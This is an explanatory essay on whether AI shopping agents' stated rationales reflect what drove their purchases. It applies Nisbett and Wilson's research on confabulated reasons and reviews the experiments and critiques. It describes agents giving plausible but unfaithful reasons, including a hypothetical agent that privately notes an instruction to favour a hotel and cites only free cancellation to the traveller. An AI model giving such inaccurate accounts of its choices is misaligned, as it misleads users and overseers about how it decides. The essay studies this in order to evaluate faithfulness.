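# Do AI shopping agents know why they bought it? Nisbett and Wilson's account of confabulated reasons, applied to agents' stated rationales

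## What would make a stated reason the real reason for a purchase?

AI shopping agents are programs that search, compare and buy on a person's behalf. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reads web pages, picks a product, hotel or flight, and usually writes a reason, or rationale, for the pick. The rationale reads much like one a person would give, but it may not identify what produced the choice. Psychologists have argued for nearly half a century over whether people's own stated reasons identify what produced their choices.

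Much of that argument goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) calls it perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by consulting a causal theory rather than by looking inward and observing the causes. A causal theory is a general belief about what makes anyone choose such things, and people report whatever it makes plausible. This bears on agents because language models learn from human writing, which is full of such theories, and so can produce a good-sounding reason for almost any purchase. When, then, does a stated rationale match the factors that produced the purchase?

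### A hotel booking

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a hotel room in Lisbon. The results page lists three hotels at the same price and distance from the station. The Alder, at the top, offers free cancellation. The Birch, in the middle, includes breakfast, and the Cedar, at the bottom, has the best guest reviews. The agent books the Alder and writes that it chose the hotel for its free cancellation.

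In a second run of the task, the Birch is at the top of the list and the Alder is in the middle, with every price, room and cancellation policy unchanged. This time the agent books the Birch and writes that it chose the hotel for its breakfast. Either rationale alone would satisfy most travellers, but together they look odd, because free cancellation was on offer both times and only the order of the list had changed.

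A factor is a driver of a choice if changing it, and nothing else, would have changed the choice or its probability. By this definition, the order of the listings was a driver of the booking. The definition includes probability because language models usually produce text with some randomness. The same agent can book the Alder on one run and the Cedar on the next with nothing changed, so a single switch might be chance. To see whether order matters, one has to run each order many times and compare how often the agent books each hotel.

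Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, quantify this idea for models that answer multiple-choice questions. They change one factor in the question, hold the rest fixed, and measure how far the model's distribution of answers moves. They use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ, and average it over all the other values the factor could have taken. The result applies only to that question. Free cancellation might affect an agent's choice in most bookings but not in this one.

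The definition works best when a researcher can change one factor without changing another, as Matton and colleagues assume. That is easy with the order of a list but harder with price, since a very cheap room may also look like a bad one. Backup reasons are also a problem. If the Alder had offered both free cancellation and the lowest price, and either alone would have won the booking, removing free cancellation would not change the choice, though it seems wrong to conclude that free cancellation played no part. A tester would have to remove both together to see the effect.

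### Faithful and plausible rationales

The terms "plausible" and "faithful" come from research on explaining machine-learning models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A shopping agent's rationale is faithful if it names the factors that drove the purchase and does not credit any that made no difference.

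A rationale can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. If the agent had written "I booked the Alder because it was first on the page", the statement would have been faithful, but the traveller would probably have taken it for a software fault. "Because it offers free cancellation" is plausible whatever the agent did. It would also be faithful if the agent booked the hotel with free cancellation wherever it appeared in the list, and didn't book the Alder once the offer was removed.

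Finding a rationale sensible does not establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not use human judgement to evaluate faithfulness, because people judge plausibility instead. Anyone who already understood how the model decided would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Researchers cannot observe the decision process directly either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that their tests are therefore proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

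A rationale can be unfaithful by leaving out a factor that influenced the choice or by citing one that made no difference. In the hotel example, reordering the list showed only that the agent's rationale left out a factor that influenced the choice. To learn whether free cancellation mattered, a tester would restore the original order and delete free cancellation from the Alder's listing. If the agent still booked the Alder just as often, its rationale would also have cited a factor that made no difference. If the agent switched to another hotel, free cancellation did influence the choice and the rationale was incomplete.

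Nisbett and Wilson sorted their own demonstrations into the same two categories, failing to report influences that had an effect and reporting influences that had none. Kulesza and colleagues, who studied explanations in a recommendation system, used the terms soundness and completeness, which *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) describes as "nothing but the truth" and "the whole truth". Matton and colleagues combine both errors in one score. They measure the size of each factor's effect and how often the model's explanations imply that it mattered, then compute the correlation between the two across factors. A high score means that the explanations often cite the factors with large effects and seldom cite those with negligible effects.

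A traveller who never learns that a hotel's position in the list affects the agent's choice has no reason to ask whether hotels pay for the top slot. If the traveller wrongly believes the agent chose a hotel for its cancellation terms, they may tell the agent next time that their dates are fixed, expecting a different choice, and get the same hotel.

A stated reason can leave out some causes without being wrong, though. Miller (2017) surveys philosophical and psychological work on everyday explanation in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. He reports that people rarely if ever expect the complete cause of an event and instead pick one or two causes to explain it. They also ask contrastive questions. The traveller wants to know why the agent booked the Alder rather than the Birch, and the fact that the Alder is in Lisbon does not answer that, even though the agent would not have booked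 it in Porto. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and treat every explanation as an approximation that loses information by definition, so no method will be strictly faithful. They want a graded measure that lets a researcher call an explanation faithful enough to be useful.

A fair summary, then, leaves out minor causes. If a better photograph made the agent slightly more likely to choose the Alder, the agent could omit it without misleading anyone. List order is not minor here, because changing it changed the booking, and it directly answers the traveller's question. There is no agreed line between these cases. A workable test is whether a reader who believed the rationale would predict the agent's next choice badly.

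### Confabulation, lies and honest mistakes

Confabulation means giving a false or ungrounded reason without intent to deceive. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, emphasizes the lack of grounding, arguing that people confabulate when they tell a story that they sincerely believe but that the relevant evidence does not support. Someone without access to the evidence can still be right by luck, so a confabulated reason can be faithful. An agent that wrote "free cancellation" after every booking would be giving a faithful reason whenever free cancellation had in fact decided the choice.

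Bortolotti counts a report as a lie or deceit, rather than confabulation, when the person knows it to be untrue or ill-grounded. This distinction is harder to apply to an agent because philosophers dispute whether a language model believes or intends anything, but one can still look for differences in the record. Suppose the agent mentioned an instruction to favour the Alder in its working text, then cited only free cancellation in its message to the traveller. That would resemble deceit far more than a case in which the agent never wrote anything about list position.

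*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) handles the difficulty by using functional definitions that don't require an inner life. An explanation is coherent if its steps are consistent with one another, and grounded if the cause it states matches what observably happens. A reader can check coherence from the text alone, but checking grounding requires comparing the explanation with the world. The paper's cases concern why a technical change works, for instance in optimizing a compiler, rather than why a model chose something. The distinction also applies to a model's choices, and the Alder rationale is coherent by this definition.

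A stated reason can be the real reason even when it rests on a mistake about the product. Bortolotti imagines three shoppers who each take the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and explain that it was the brightest. Sylvia chose it because she believed it was the brightest, so she reported her reason correctly even though the belief was false. Roberto confabulated, because the position of the stockings influenced his choice without his knowing it and he gave brightness as his reason. An agent could make Sylvia's mistake if it misread the Alder's terms, booked because it believed cancellation was free, and said so. Its rationale would be faithful, though the traveller would still face a fee.

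Bortolotti notes a complication in Sylvia's case, which is that position may have made that pair seem brighter to her. Her belief would then have driven the choice, but position would have produced the belief. Similarly, an agent on the hotel site might record more detail about whichever hotel it reads first, and then choose that hotel because of the detail. "I chose it for free cancellation" would be true but would leave out the effect of reading order.

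Researchers disagree about how much credit such an answer deserves. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) distinguishes reporting a quality one perceived, which people may do accurately, from identifying the cues behind the perception. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that sceptical readings of Nisbett and Wilson wrongly treat the causes of a decision process, rather than the process itself, as the target of introspection. But earlier causes still matter to a buyer who wants to know what would have changed the purchase. If the agent stops booking the Alder when it is moved down the page, then position is a driver of the choice, whether it works directly or through what the agent notices.

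Bortolotti's third shopper, Swati, also chose because of position, but she took the question "why did you choose this pair?" as a request to justify her choice. She gave what would be a good reason for buying stockings and did not try to trace how she had chosen them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* sets out the standard philosophical distinction between reasons that favour an action, reasons in light of which someone acts, and reasons that explain why the action happened. For example, a reduction in child obesity might favour a tax on sugary drinks, but a government might pass the tax because some of its members own shares in a company selling low-sugar drinks.

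Free cancellation is a reason to book the Alder, however the agent came to choose it. Swati's stated reason did not justify the choice, because the four pairs were identical. The agent's does, because the hotel offers free cancellation and a traveller with uncertain plans may value it. List position explains the booking but gives nobody a reason to want the room. A justification is enough for a traveller deciding whether to keep the booking, but one deciding whether to let the agent book the next ten trips needs an explanation of how it chose.

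### What an agent writes while it shops

An agent can leave several texts behind, and they stand in different relations to the purchase. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, describe a typical arrangement, in which an agent has to put the better of two products into a shopping cart:

1. The software gives the model its task and the code of the part of the web page currently in view, without images.
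2. The model writes out its reasoning, writes notes for later steps, and names one action from a fixed set of nine, such as clicking, scrolling or switching tabs.
3. The software carries out the action and returns the new page, together with the model's earlier reasoning, notes and actions.
4. The cycle repeats until the agent adds a product to the cart or has taken ten actions.

In an example from Cherep and colleagues, the agent is looking at a $38.99 headset. In its reasoning, it lists the price, rating and stock, and concludes that it should see the other product before comparing the two. It switches tabs. In its notes from the same step, it repeats the price and rating and adds that the headset cannot be returned, which its reasoning does not mention. The full sequence of pages, notes and actions is called the agent's trajectory.

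A model's reasoning trace is the text it writes before it acts. The model reads this text again at later steps, so the trace can itself drive the choice, and deleting a sentence about free cancellation might change the booking. But models can also write a paragraph of comparison that has no effect on which button they press. Cherep and colleagues caution that neither the reasoning nor the notes are necessarily faithful to how the model decided.

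Stored notes only carry facts from one page to the next. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a distinction from research on human introspection between reporting information one attended to during a task and explaining why a decision came out as it did, which takes further inference. Notes that read "Alder, free cancellation" may record the page exactly without showing whether free cancellation affected the choice.

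A post-hoc explanation is a rationale that the agent writes after the choice, for example when the traveller asks why it booked the Alder, so it cannot have influenced the booking. The model can draw on the task, the listings and the record of its own action, but an outsider with the same information could also write a convincing answer. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss an extreme version, in which a separate text generator learns from example explanations to produce one for each decision. That training rewards plausible explanations but does not ensure that they are faithful. Nisbett and Wilson also questioned their shoppers just after each had announced a choice.

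## What did Nisbett and Wilson's shopping experiments show?

Nisbett and Wilson found their best-known result by accident. They tried and failed to manipulate the smell of clothes on display, but noticed that people tended to prefer whichever garment was furthest to the right.

### Nightgowns and stockings

Nisbett and Wilson ran two studies in shops under the guise of a consumer survey. In one, 378 passers-by compared four different nightgowns, and in the other, 52 compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. An interviewer asked each person which item was the best quality, and then why they had chosen it. People chose the right-most item far more often than an even split would predict, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no, usually with a worried look, as if they had misheard or the interviewer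 were mad.

Wilson and Nisbett (1978) published a fuller account a year later. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, gives the shares for the stockings. From left to right, the four pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, which works out at 6, 9, 16 and 21 of the 52 shoppers. Shoppers chose the right-most pair 3.5 times as often as the left-most, which the 1977 paper gives as "almost four to one". If position had no effect, roughly one such study in 70 would show a split at least this uneven, so the result is unlikely to be luck, but the sample is small.

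Since the stockings were identical, the uneven split must have come from their position or something tied to it, such as the order in which people looked at them. The shoppers cited qualities of the stockings themselves, like knit or sheerness. But all four pairs were equally sheer, so sheerness can't explain why they preferred the fourth pair to the first.

We can't tell from the figures which shoppers were swayed by position. An even split would have given the right-most pair 13 choices instead of 21, so position added about eight. Some shoppers may have been right to deny that position had decided their choice, but they can't all have been.

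The nightgowns are closer to ordinary shopping because they differed from one another. Someone who said they picked the right-most nightgown for its fabric may have liked the fabric and also responded to the nightgown's position, so their reason would be incomplete rather than false. Nisbett and Wilson gave a ratio only for the stockings, where they called the effect "quite large".

Later studies disagree about which position people prefer. Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues tested the preference for the right in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, with results that Nakajima and colleagues describe as mixed. Kruglanski and colleagues found a preference for the right with athletic socks, but only when passers-by were under time pressure. Christenfeld found a preference for the middle in southern California supermarkets. Where shops stocked identical products in three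 rows, shoppers took 52% of the items from the middle row. Nakajima and colleagues repeated the supermarket study in Japan and found a preference for the right.

An earlier experiment by Nakajima and two other colleagues suggests that the hand people use affects which item they take. The experimenters put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm of each participant, supposedly for monitoring, and asked them to take products from shelves of four identical items. People who used their right hand took the right-most item 62% of the time, and people who used their left hand took the left-most 63% of the time. Hand use may matter less for the stockings, since those shoppers were judging quality rather than picking items off a shelf. Position can affect choices between identical things, but the direction of the effect depends on the setting, and researchers haven't settled why.

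### The detergent study

Nisbett and Wilson also tested whether people can tell what has brought a word to mind. They had 81 male psychology students memorise a list of word pairs, some designed to prompt particular answers later. For example, students who had learned "ocean-moon" should be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight such cues worked, and on average they doubled the share of students who gave the target answer, from 10% to 20%.

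The students then explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all could still recall nearly all of the pairs. When the experimenters asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students said the words had probably had an effect.

Nisbett and Wilson doubted that even this third knew what had influenced them. For each target word, they calculated an "awareness ratio" by dividing the number of students who reported an influence by the number whom the word pair had influenced. The second number is an estimate, because some students would have said "Tide" anyway. Suppose 20 out of 100 students who learned the word pair say "Tide", compared with 10 out of 100 who didn't learn it. The pair has then influenced about 10 students. If 5 students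 credit the pair, the awareness ratio is 50%. If 15 do, the ratio is 150% and at least 5 of them are probably wrong.

The actual ratios ran from 0 to 244%. For some words, the cue had an influence that no student reported. For others, far more students reported an influence than had probably experienced one. Even a ratio of 100% wouldn't show that the reports were accurate, since the 10 students who credited the cue might not be the 10 it had influenced.

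The doubling also means that about half of the students who gave a target answer would have given it without the cue. "My mother uses Tide" may have been a good explanation for some of them. Like the stocking experiment, this one shows that some of the group's explanations left something out, but not which ones.

### Crediting things that made no difference

In other studies, people named influences that had no measurable effect. Nisbett and Wilson asked 152 students to read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read the full extract. Others read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib, a physical description of the baby, or both. All the students then rated the extract's emotional impact.

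Cutting the descriptions changed the average rating by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who read about the messy crib said it had increased the impact. Two thirds of those who read the description of the baby said it had made a difference, and most of these said it had increased the impact.

The reports about the crib are unlikely to be accurate, even though an average can stay flat when a passage increases the impact for some readers and reduces it for others. If the passage had increased the impact for 86% of readers, the other 14% would have needed to react about six times as strongly in the opposite direction to cancel it out.

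In another experiment, 90 students watched a documentary about poor Jewish people in large cities. One group watched it while a power saw made noise in the hall outside, another watched it slightly out of focus, and a third watched it undisturbed. The students rated how interesting the film was, how much it would affect other people, and how sympathetic they found the main character. Neither the noise nor the poor focus had a detectable effect on these ratings, but 55% of the students who had heard the saw said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

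The students who watched the blurred film were more accurate. Only 27% said that the poor focus had lowered a rating, and most correctly said that it hadn't affected them. Nisbett and Wilson called this the only case of reasonably good accuracy that they found. The difference between the two groups is hard to explain by how much each disturbance affected the ratings, because neither seems to have affected them at all.

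An unpublished study by Borgida, Nisbett and Tversky comes closest to testing whether people's reports track the size of an influence. Sixty students guessed how the average student would behave in three experiments, and some first learned how one participant had behaved. This information pulled guesses strongly towards that participant's behaviour in some cases but had no such effect in others. The students reported relying on it moderately every time, so their reports didn't reflect how much it had influenced them.

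### How far do these results generalise?

Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations where they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, either because an influence would be hard to notice or because an irrelevant factor would look important. The error rate in their studies therefore can't be used to estimate how often people misreport their reasons in daily life.

Nisbett and Wilson also reported that they were bad at picking such cases. Most of the factors they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they expected to be irrelevant turned out to matter. By their own account, they were no better at predicting the effects than the participants were at reporting them. This makes it harder to dismiss the results as clever selection, but it doesn't show that the situations were typical. A shopper who rejects stockings because they have a hole probably knows why,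 and none of these experiments tested a reason that obvious.

The wording and timing of the questions may also have affected the answers. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that shoppers might have known that position affected their choices but denied it to avoid looking foolish. In the film study, the experimenter apologised for the poor viewing conditions before asking whether they had affected the ratings, which could have encouraged students to say yes. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that such pressure might explain some reports of influences that had no effect.

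Embarrassment explains the detergent results less convincingly. Students had little reason to be embarrassed about saying that a list they had just memorised had made them think of a word, and a third of them said so when the experimenters suggested it. But the number who agreed often bore little relation to the number the cue had influenced.

Nisbett and Wilson added that people may have been right to name something else as the more important cause. The manipulated factors sometimes doubled or even quadrupled the rate of a response, but may not have been enough to produce the response alone. A student might have needed both the word pair and a mother who used Tide to name Tide. The student's explanation would then name one real cause and leave out another.

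### Remote and immediate causes

The main objection to the stocking study is that the interviewer may have asked about the wrong cause. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), distinguish between immediate causes, which operate at the moment of choice, and remote causes, which helped bring about the immediate ones. Suppose your mother told you when you were a child that spinach is a good source of iron, and you now order it because you believe it is healthy. You may have forgotten her advice, but you still know why you ordered the spinach. Newell and Shanks think it would be a mistake to attribute your decision to an unconscious influence.

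They argue that position was a remote cause of this kind. People usually look at a row of items one at a time, and Wilson and Nisbett confirmed that the shoppers went from left to right. Suppose a shopper prefers the current pair if it is no worse than the previous one. Each new pair is no worse than the last, so it becomes the favourite, and the shopper ends up with the fourth and right-most pair after comparing only quality.

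If shoppers did this, Newell and Shanks say, they were correct to cite quality and to deny that position had influenced them. They compare the shoppers to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that person. A fair test would have asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in sequence. Newell and Shanks call this requirement "relevance", meaning a test of awareness should ask about the information people used to decide. They credit the argument to Smith and Miller (1978).

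The sequence rule is plausible, but it doesn't fit the choices exactly. If every shopper had followed it and seen the pairs as equal, they would all have chosen the right-most pair, but only 40% did. Perhaps some shoppers used another rule, or imagined small differences in quality that favoured an earlier pair.

Even with this rule, "quality" is also an incomplete explanation. When the pairs are identical, every comparison of quality ends in a tie, and the shopper's habit of preferring the later pair settles the choice. The shoppers didn't mention that habit either. In a commentary on Newell and Shanks, the philosopher Louise Antony asks why people didn't report such a procedure if they were following it.

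Antony's own answer is that the stocking study practically invites people to confabulate. Nobody had a good reason to prefer one identical pair to another, so they had no such reason to discover by introspection. She compares this to testing colour vision in dim light. People might know their reasons perfectly well when they have some. This seriously limits what the stocking study can establish, but it applies less clearly to the nightgown study, where the items differed and people still favoured the right-most one.

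It is also uncertain whether shoppers judged quality before they chose. In another study, Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the cold version found them irritating. These students said that disliking these features had made them like him less. The experiment indicates that, instead, disliking him made them dislike the features. A shopper might likewise choose the last pair and then come to see it as sheerer, in which case quality wouldn't be even an immediate cause of the choice.

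In *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell defend their distinction against critics but concede that many tests of awareness ask about knowledge people may have constructed after deciding. Even when people report a belief at the time of a decision, it is hard to show that the belief caused the decision. The stocking study therefore can't establish that the shoppers were unaware of their immediate reasons, though the sequence account leaves open whether they reported those reasons correctly.

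*Telling Just What We Know*, an article published in the journal *Philosophy* in December 2025, distinguishes deciding from the causes of deciding. By this distinction, a shopper could be aware of comparing the stockings and settling on one without knowing what caused that choice. The article also argues that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning and retrospection. Someone who answers an interviewer after choosing has to remember the decision and may have to work out an explanation. Either step could produce a wrong answer, even if the person was aware of the decision as it happened.

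Nisbett and Wilson had partly allowed for this. They wrote that their studies could not show that people are never accurate about their mental processes. To test that, experimenters might have to interrupt people during a decision or train them to introspect. Their evidence concerned the explanations people give seconds or minutes later, which are the kind that anyone asking "why did you buy it?" usually gets.

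The best reply to both objections is one Nisbett and Wilson made about earlier experiments in social psychology. Whatever went on in people's minds, something about the factor the experimenters changed made a difference, and people didn't mention it. Similarly, if a shopper chose the last pair of stockings because she compared them from left to right, moving that pair to the start of the row could have changed her choice, so position still affected what she chose.

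"I ordered spinach because it's healthy" leaves out a remote cause, the mother's advice, but it still gives a listener a good idea of what the person will order next time. But a listener who believed "I chose this pair because it's the sheerest" would expect the shopper to choose the same pair after someone had rearranged the row, and would often be wrong. The flat-hunter's choice has the same problem if the last flat won only because it was last. In that case, the order of the viewings describes what mattered better than "Thursday" does.

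Even if both objections are right, the stocking study is still evidence that people can give a sensible reason for a purchase, leave out something that affected it, and deny that effect when asked. It does not establish that they had no access to how they made their decision or that their reasons are usually wrong. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people who knew position was affecting their judgement would try to correct for it. An interviewer could have tested this more directly by asking each shopper whether they would choose the same pair from a reversed row, and then letting them choose from one.

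## When did Nisbett and Wilson expect stated reasons to be accurate?

Nisbett and Wilson thought people are often right about their reasons, and they tried to predict when. Their prediction depends on where they thought stated reasons come from.

### Causal theories

Suppose someone says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that this person had found the cause by introspection. They thought the person had more likely asked why people in general enjoy parties, found a plausible answer, and quickly checked that their worst enemies weren't there. Only the check uses private information, and an outsider could apply the same causal theory just as well.

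The paper gives four sources for such theories, each of which can supply a reason for a purchase:

1. A culture or subculture may have an explicit rule. An office manager says she took the lowest bid because company policy requires it.
2. A culture may also supply unstated assumptions about what leads to what. Most people assume that a free sample wins customers over, so a man who tasted the cheese and then bought it says the sample persuaded him.
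3. Someone may have noticed that two things go together, and explain a full trolley by saying that they always overspend when they shop hungry.
4. When none of these helps, people can make up a theory from associations. A shopper who can't say why she chose a pillow called Cloud may credit the name, because clouds suggest softness.

Nisbett and Wilson cite research by Chapman and Chapman that casts doubt on the third source, even though it sounds like the most solid. People missed strong connections that their theories didn't predict, and saw predicted connections that didn't exist.

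In Nisbett and Wilson's account, reports usually go wrong because people apply a reasonable causal theory to a case it doesn't fit, as the stocking shoppers did when they cited sheerness. Such errors don't mean that most causal theories are false.

### When the theory fits

Nisbett and Wilson expected a report to be accurate when three conditions were met. The factors that influenced the response come readily to mind, they are plausible causes of it, and there are few or no other factors that could plausibly be mistaken for causes. A customer's explanation that she returned a kettle because it leaked meets all three. The leak is easy to remember and a plausible reason for the return, and the kettle has no other obvious fault.

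Nisbett and Wilson found two bodies of research in which people had been fairly accurate. In the first, an experimenter says "good" whenever a volunteer utters a certain kind of word, such as a plural noun, and the volunteer starts to say more of them. Later researchers reported that, under close questioning, everyone who had learned in this way could identify the link between their words and the praise. The three conditions predict this, because the word "good" was almost the only thing that happened during the session. When Rosenfeld and Baer (1969) disguised the link by letting volunteers believe that they themselves were the experimenters, the volunteers didn't report it, even under extensive questioning.

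In the second body of research, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers said how heavily they relied on each piece of information when they made a diagnosis or assessed a stock. Researchers compared these answers with attribute weights estimated from the experts' actual judgments. A 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein found serious discrepancies, but almost every study also found some correspondence. Nisbett and Wilson attributed the correspondence to training. Stockbrokers learn how much weight earnings should get, so they could probably have given the same answers before assessing any stocks.

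### Circumstances that breed error

Delay was perhaps the most important cause of error on Nisbett and Wilson's list. A shopper who answers within seconds usually still remembers what was on the shelf. A year later, she may have forgotten that she bought a coat because a friend was wearing one, and may say she bought it because it looked warm. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped as time passed.

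Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be especially blind to what they called the mechanics of judgment, such as order, position and contrast. For example, a $900 sofa may look reasonably priced to someone who has just seen one for $2,500. But having seen a more expensive sofa hardly sounds like a reason to like this one, so the buyer is unlikely to mention it, even if they remember the other sofa.

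Context is also easy to miss because a question about a wine directs attention to the wine, so the shopper may not think of the music in the shop. But if someone mentions the music, it may seem a plausible influence, and the shopper may credit it even if it had no effect. The students who blamed the power saw for their film ratings seem to have made this mistake.

People also tend to overlook things that did not happen. A customer might stay with a phone company for ten years because it has never sent a wrong bill, but say they stay for the good coverage. Similarly, a salesperson's posture and tone of voice may help sell a car, but there are few words for such cues, so the buyer will find it easier to recall what the salesperson said.

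Finally, people look for causes about as large as the effect. The insomniacs Storms and Nisbett questioned tended to attribute their bad sleep to stress or chronic anxiety and overlook smaller causes, such as an overheated bedroom. Similarly, a couple who chose a house partly because the sun was out during the viewing would probably say they chose it for the schools.

A reminder would help with only some of these errors. It could help people recall a friend's coat or a run of correct bills, which are plausible reasons once they come to mind. It would help less with order and contrast, which people tend to reject as reasons even when an interviewer suggests them, and it could create a new error about context.

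### The job applicant experiment

If this account is right, the same people should be accurate about some judgments and inaccurate about others, and outsiders should be as accurate as they are in both cases. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre.

They varied five facts independently. The file either included or left out four of them: that the applicant was physically attractive, had superb academic results, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. The fifth was whether the reader expected to meet her or a different applicant.

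The readers rated how much they liked the applicant, how sympathetic she would be to clients' problems, how intelligent she was, and how flexible she would be. They then reported how each fact had influenced each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked the person.

The true effect of a fact is the average rating from readers who saw it minus the average from readers who didn't. Nisbett and Bellows correlated the average reported effects with these true effects. The correlation is 1 if the reported effects rise exactly in line with the true effects, around 0 if there is no relation, and negative if facts with higher reported effects tended to have lower true effects.

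| Judgment | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence. Nisbett and Bellows had predicted this, because the culture has fairly clear rules about what should count as a sign of intelligence. They chose the other judgments partly because social psychologists had found surprising influences on them. For example, people tend to give higher ratings to someone they expect to meet. The observers' predictions for intelligence correlated .98 with the true effects, but their predictions for the other three judgments were about as inaccurate as the readers' reports.

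Each of these correlations is calculated from only five pairs of averages, one for each fact, so the individual figures are imprecise. If we treat the five facts as a random sample, a correlation of .14 is compatible with a true value between about −.85 and .91. The high agreement between readers and observers on all four judgments is harder to explain by chance.

### The observer test

Psychologists had usually counted a correct report as evidence of awareness. The intelligence ratings show that this standard is too lenient, since observers who had never read the file were just as accurate as the participants who had. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed counting a report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the predictions of observers who have a general description of the situation and the response.

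For the stockbrokers, Nisbett and Wilson suggested "causal theory controls". A researcher would ask brokers how much weight they give each factor before they saw any stocks, or ask what weights the average broker uses. The researcher would then check whether the brokers' reports about their own judgments predicted their actual weights any better than those answers did. MacCoun (1983), in *In Search of Introspection*, describes a study by Kraut and Lewis that made a similar calculation. People's reports of what had influenced them correlated .42 with the actual influences, but only .15 once the researchers allowed for what uninformed observers expected.

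Beating the observers is more informative than failing to beat them. The observers scored .98 on the intelligence ratings, which left the readers almost no room to do better, so those ratings can't show whether the readers had inside knowledge. The other three judgments are better evidence, because the readers had plenty of room to beat the observers and didn't. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, a 1981 critique, argues that similarity between the two groups is a confounded measure of access. The groups could give the same answers even if the readers used inside knowledge and the observers didn't.

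A partial replication of the applicant experiment found another condition in which reports were accurate. Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, gave 96 business students a similar file with three varied facts. They told half of the students to form an overall impression of the applicant and the other half to memorise as many details as they could. The correlation between reported and true effects was .25 for the students told to form an impression and .97 for those told to memorise details.

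The two groups gave much the same reports but made different judgments, so the students who memorised the file don't seem to have looked inward more carefully. Students who were forming an impression tended to penalise the applicant for her car accident, while those memorising details rated her as more sensitive to other people's problems, as common sense predicts. The impression group's reports correlated .85 with the true effects in the memorising group. Beauvois and Cambon concluded that the memorisers had probably used their causal theories to make the judgments as well as to explain them. A shopper who compares two phones against a written list of requirements may likewise give accurate reasons, because the shopper uses the list both to choose a phone and to explain the choice.

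### Smith and Miller's objections

Smith and Miller argued in a 1978 reply, *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, that Nisbett and Wilson's theory can't be falsified. If a wrong report shows that people lack access to their mental processes, and a right one shows only that their causal beliefs happened to fit, then no report counts against the theory. This flaw would be serious if Nisbett and Wilson had explained each result afterwards, but they predicted which reports would be accurate in the applicant experiment, and the observer test establishes what would count as contrary evidence. MacCoun also thought the flaw was not fatal, provided that researchers fix their definitions beforehand.

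Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Wilson's definition of causality ruled out from the start that people could have access to the causes of their behaviour. An experimenter learns what the spilled coffee did by comparing readers who knew about it with readers who didn't, but each reader was in only one group and had nothing to compare. Nisbett and Ross answered in 1980 that "life itself has a between design". A shopper usually sees a jacket either with a sale sign or without one, and still claims to know whether the sign mattered. Nisbett and Ross added that people who see both versions can notice how their own ratings change, so an accurate report might come from watching their behaviour rather than from introspection.

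The objection with the most evidence is that averages can hide what individuals know about themselves. Suppose everyone overstates the effect of good looks, but the people whom looks influenced most also report the most influence. The average report is then wrong, even though people do know something about what influenced them. Smith and Miller reanalysed the applicant experiment person by person and found small but statistically significant correlations. Readers who said a fact had influenced them tended to have given higher ratings than the average for that fact.

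This weakens the claim that the reports had no accuracy, but it isn't clear evidence of introspection. A reader who remembered giving the applicant a high rating could have inferred that the attractive things in the file had impressed her. An observer who knew her rating could have drawn the same conclusion, but the observers in this experiment didn't know it.

### White's experiment and its replication

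In 1980 Peter White published an experiment designed to avoid these problems. As MacCoun describes it, each participant rated 32 fictitious people, so White could calculate how much each kind of information had influenced that participant. One group reported on the influences right after each rating, and another did so a week later, when they had presumably forgotten how they made the judgments and had only their general theories to go on. The first group was significantly more accurate on three of the traits, but the difference disappeared when White averaged across people.

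The best reply is *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987), which reanalysed White's data and found no evidence that remembering the process makes reports more accurate. Its new experiment, with 51 undergraduates and a modified design, didn't support White's hypothesis either.

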